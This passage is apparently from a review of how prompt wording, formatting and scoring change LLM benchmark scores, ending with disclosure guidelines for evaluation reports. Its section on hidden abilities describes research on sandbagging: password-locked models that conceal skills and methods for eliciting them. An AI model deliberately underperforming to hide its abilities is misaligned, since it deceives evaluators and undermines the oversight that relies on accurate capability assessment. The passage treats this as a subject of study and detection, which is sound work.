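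A prompt can also appear to have a large effect on a small set of problems that disappears on a larger set. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt contained just the question, another added an expert persona and a prescribed method of reasoning, and a third told the model to reply with only a letter. On 77 questions, a distilled 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2% with the bare question and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, and the difference among the three prompts was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). On another 1,037 questions, the model scored 63.2% with the bare question and 62.7% with the letter-only prompt.

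The lack of a significant difference does not show that two prompts are equivalent, so Ku also tested whether the data could rule out a difference of more than 2 points. The data could do so in all nine comparisons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but in none for the two smallest models, whose scores varied more. The result for the strong models is less informative than it looks, because they got about 98% of the questions right and no prompt could have raised their scores by much. The expert prompt also changed the persona and the reasoning method together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

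### Sensitivity to formatting and wording

A paired margin applies only to the exact wording of the two prompts, and early studies suggested that other wordings could give very different results. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details such as capital letters, colons, spacing and option numbering, and kept the worked examples and their order fixed. They tried ten random formats for each of 53 tasks. The gap between the best and worst format had a median of 7.5 points and reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, a different format reversed the lead by at least 2 points 14% of the time. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant in paired tests.

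Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead, testing about 200 versions for each of 25 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. They ran each version on only 100 problems, so chance explains some of the spread, but it can't easily explain changes this large.

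Much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts can come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they scored Gemma-2-9B by the probability it assigned to each option. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and another language model judged it, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between different templates' model rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

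That comparison changes both the marking and the model's task, because a model scored on option probabilities doesn't write an answer. MATH allows a cleaner comparison, since the model wrote its answers under both methods. The marking program there could recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both). Rule-based marking can therefore work well if the rules are flexible enough.

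People also marked a sample of the answers. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 templates, but on the much harder GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Changing the template changed many individual answers, even though the total scores stayed about the same.

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four models from 2024 on seven benchmarks with five answer formats and measured how often a program could read the answers. The gap between the best and worst format averaged 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2 points for Qwen2.5-72B. When the prompt demanded an answer in JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually put formatting marks around it that the program could not handle. Only 2.8% of its replies were readable and 0.7% counted as right. Some of the failures may come from Mehta's 24-token limit on replies, which is too short for the format that asked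 for reasoning first.

Better marking cannot fix every format failure. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) examines a prompt that told models to put their answer in a box and showed a box with the word "ANSWER" in it. Some replies copied that box, so no marking program could find an answer in them. Such replies provide little evidence about the models' mathematical ability.

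Romanou and colleagues used six multiple-choice benchmarks to test how much sensitivity remains in stronger models. They grouped their changes into four kinds and recorded the largest drop in accuracy within each. The table shows these drops in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
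| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst results in each group, so a typical change does less damage. Unlike formatting changes, errors in the words can make the question itself harder to read. For Opus 4.5, written reasoning reduced the average loss from such errors only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 with reasoning on lost an average of 14.7 points to simulated keyboard errors. This was the largest such loss among the frontier models and settings tested, although it was measured on samples of 100.

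Romanou and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of the variation in the two commercial models' results to changes in the prompt, and about half in most of the open-weight models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes only 2.7% to prompt wording on MMLU, where four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Romanou and colleagues count every answer that changes between right and wrong, while Messing measures uncertainty in the average score, where changes in opposite directions cancel. In the paired example, the two prompts gave different results on 12.4% of the problems, but their scores differed by only 3.6 points. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their count includes random changes. Messing kept the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same across wordings.

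Sensitivity also depends on how well the model can do the task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine models under 24 settings that varied the wording, examples, temperature and formatting. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer every time. Accuracy explained 92% of the differences in consistency. On IMDB film reviews, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions.

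Part of this relation is unavoidable, because a model that is nearly always right must usually repeat the same answer. The researchers compare their results with a chance level of 33% to 54% on IMDB, but this assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on every question. A model that answers most questions correctly and always misses the same few would easily exceed that level. Accuracy doesn't fully explain consistency, though. On the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%, although their accuracies differed by one point.

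### One prompt, an average or the best prompt

| Reported score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One standard prompt | How well does the model do with exactly this prompt? |
| Average over several prompts | How well does it do when people word the same request in different ways? |
| Best prompt, tested on separate problems | How well does it do after someone has tuned the prompt for it? |

Whether evaluators compare models by their best prompt or by their average over all prompts can change which model looks best. In one of Mizrahi and colleagues' tasks, which asked for rhyming words, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B came first with 74% accuracy when each model used its best prompt, but they averaged only 17% and 15% over all the prompts. A company that will build one fixed prompt into a product would care about the best-prompt accuracy, while a developer who expects users to write their own prompts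 would care about the average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise says that how strictly evaluators standardize prompts should depend on the goal, but that they should always mark answers the same way.

An average needs enough prompts as well as enough problems. In a simplified version of Messing's formula, the variance of the average score is

*σ*²(problems) ÷ *N* + *σ*²(prompts) ÷ *V* + *σ*²(both) ÷ (*N* × *V*),

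where *N* is the number of problems, *V* is the number of prompts, and the last term covers differences in how prompts affect particular problems. More problems reduce the first and last terms but not the middle one, so a margin of error based on one prompt becomes more misleading as the benchmark grows. Messing advises evaluators not to average over answer-at-once and step-by-step prompts, because these may measure different abilities. In the factorial experiment, the evaluator would write several wordings for each of the eight versions and average within each version.

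The highest-scoring prompt needs a final score from separate problems because its lead may be partly luck. If 20 prompts were equally good and any two of them disagreed on 62 of 500 problems, as A and B did, the highest score would be about 2 points above the average by chance alone. This advantage would disappear on new problems. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) considers choosing more cautiously, by subtracting a penalty from a prompt's average score if its results vary between runs.

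Comparing models on their best prompts is fair only if every model gets the same amount of prompt tuning. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) demonstrates this with six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Each model ranked first or close to first when it had its best prompt and the others had their worst.

### Low scores and hidden abilities

A low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability, even with the best prompt found. The model may have misunderstood the task, refused it or run out of tokens, and a prompt that no one tried might have worked.

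Researchers can study what prompts miss by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) uses models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers know the ability is there because the password brings it out, but another prompt that does so is very hard to find. Fine-tuning on a small number of good solutions was often enough to recover the ability, even when the solutions came from a restricted subject area. Reinforcement learning, which only requires someone to judge the model's answers, also often worked, but less reliably.

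Fine-tuning could also teach a new skill instead of revealing an existing one. This is less likely because the solutions are few and cover a narrow subject area. An evaluator could check by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the ability.

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared prompting and fine-tuning as ways to recover models' hidden abilities. Prompting could recover these abilities on multiple-choice questions, but in code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered them in the models that the researchers had made most resistant.

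Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, achieved similar results by replacing the value of a model's activations along one direction with a reference value from honest answering. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy. For a model that scores 25% when locked and 70% when honest, recovering 94% of the gap would mean a score of about 67%. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the value came close to the honest one, which helps explain why adding to the activations often fails.

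Le and colleagues used grade-school science questions to find a direction that also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. But the direction differed depending on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made the model underperform. An evaluator who does not know the cause may therefore look for the wrong direction.

The newest follow-up, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), tests changes to selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. It compares this approach with methods including putting five worked examples in the prompt, supplying the first words of the reply, and fine-tuning. Changing certain heads revealed hidden abilities and had little effect on accuracy when the models were answering honestly. The small effect on honest accuracy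 matters because a method that raised it might be adding ability.

These experiments show that a model can score poorly under many prompts despite having a strong ability, but not how often this happens in ordinary models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training or because they reason about their situation. A failure that persists after fine-tuning is still better evidence of inability than a failure under prompting alone, but many outside evaluators cannot fine-tune the models they test.

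### What an evaluation report should disclose

Guidelines on what to disclose overlap but differ in detail. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls for reporting at least the exact template, the decoding settings, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. It also distinguishes running the same prompt again, which tests whether a result is repeatable, from changing the wording, examples or settings, which tests whether it is robust. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, calls for a list of the methods used to bring out a model's abilities, including any fine-tuning. The International Network asks evaluators who tune a prompt to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

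Confidence results need further details, because small changes in the request can alter the ratings.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, with the system message and the worked examples in order | Each part can change both answers and ratings |
| Model version, temperature, reasoning setting and token limit | A reasoning model may work out the answer before a supposedly advance rating |
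| Answer extraction rule, and the share of replies it could not read | Unreadable replies can look like wrong answers |
| Number of prompts tried, and the problems used to choose among them | The best of many prompts scores too high on the problems used to choose it |
| Wording and scale of the confidence request, and whether it came before or after the answer | Different formats gave ratings that hardly agreed |
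| Treatment of missing ratings, conversion of labels to numbers, and any later adjustment | These steps can create or remove apparent overconfidence |
| Accuracy, AUROC, Brier score and calibration error with its bins, plus how often the model used each rating | A low calibration error alone may come from giving nearly every answer the same rating |

The most useful addition is a file with the result and confidence rating for every problem under every prompt. Readers can then recalculate the calibration error with other bins or check whether two prompts fail on the same problems. They could not calculate the 3.1-point margin from the totals of 380 and 398 alone, because it depends on the 62 problems where the prompts disagreed.
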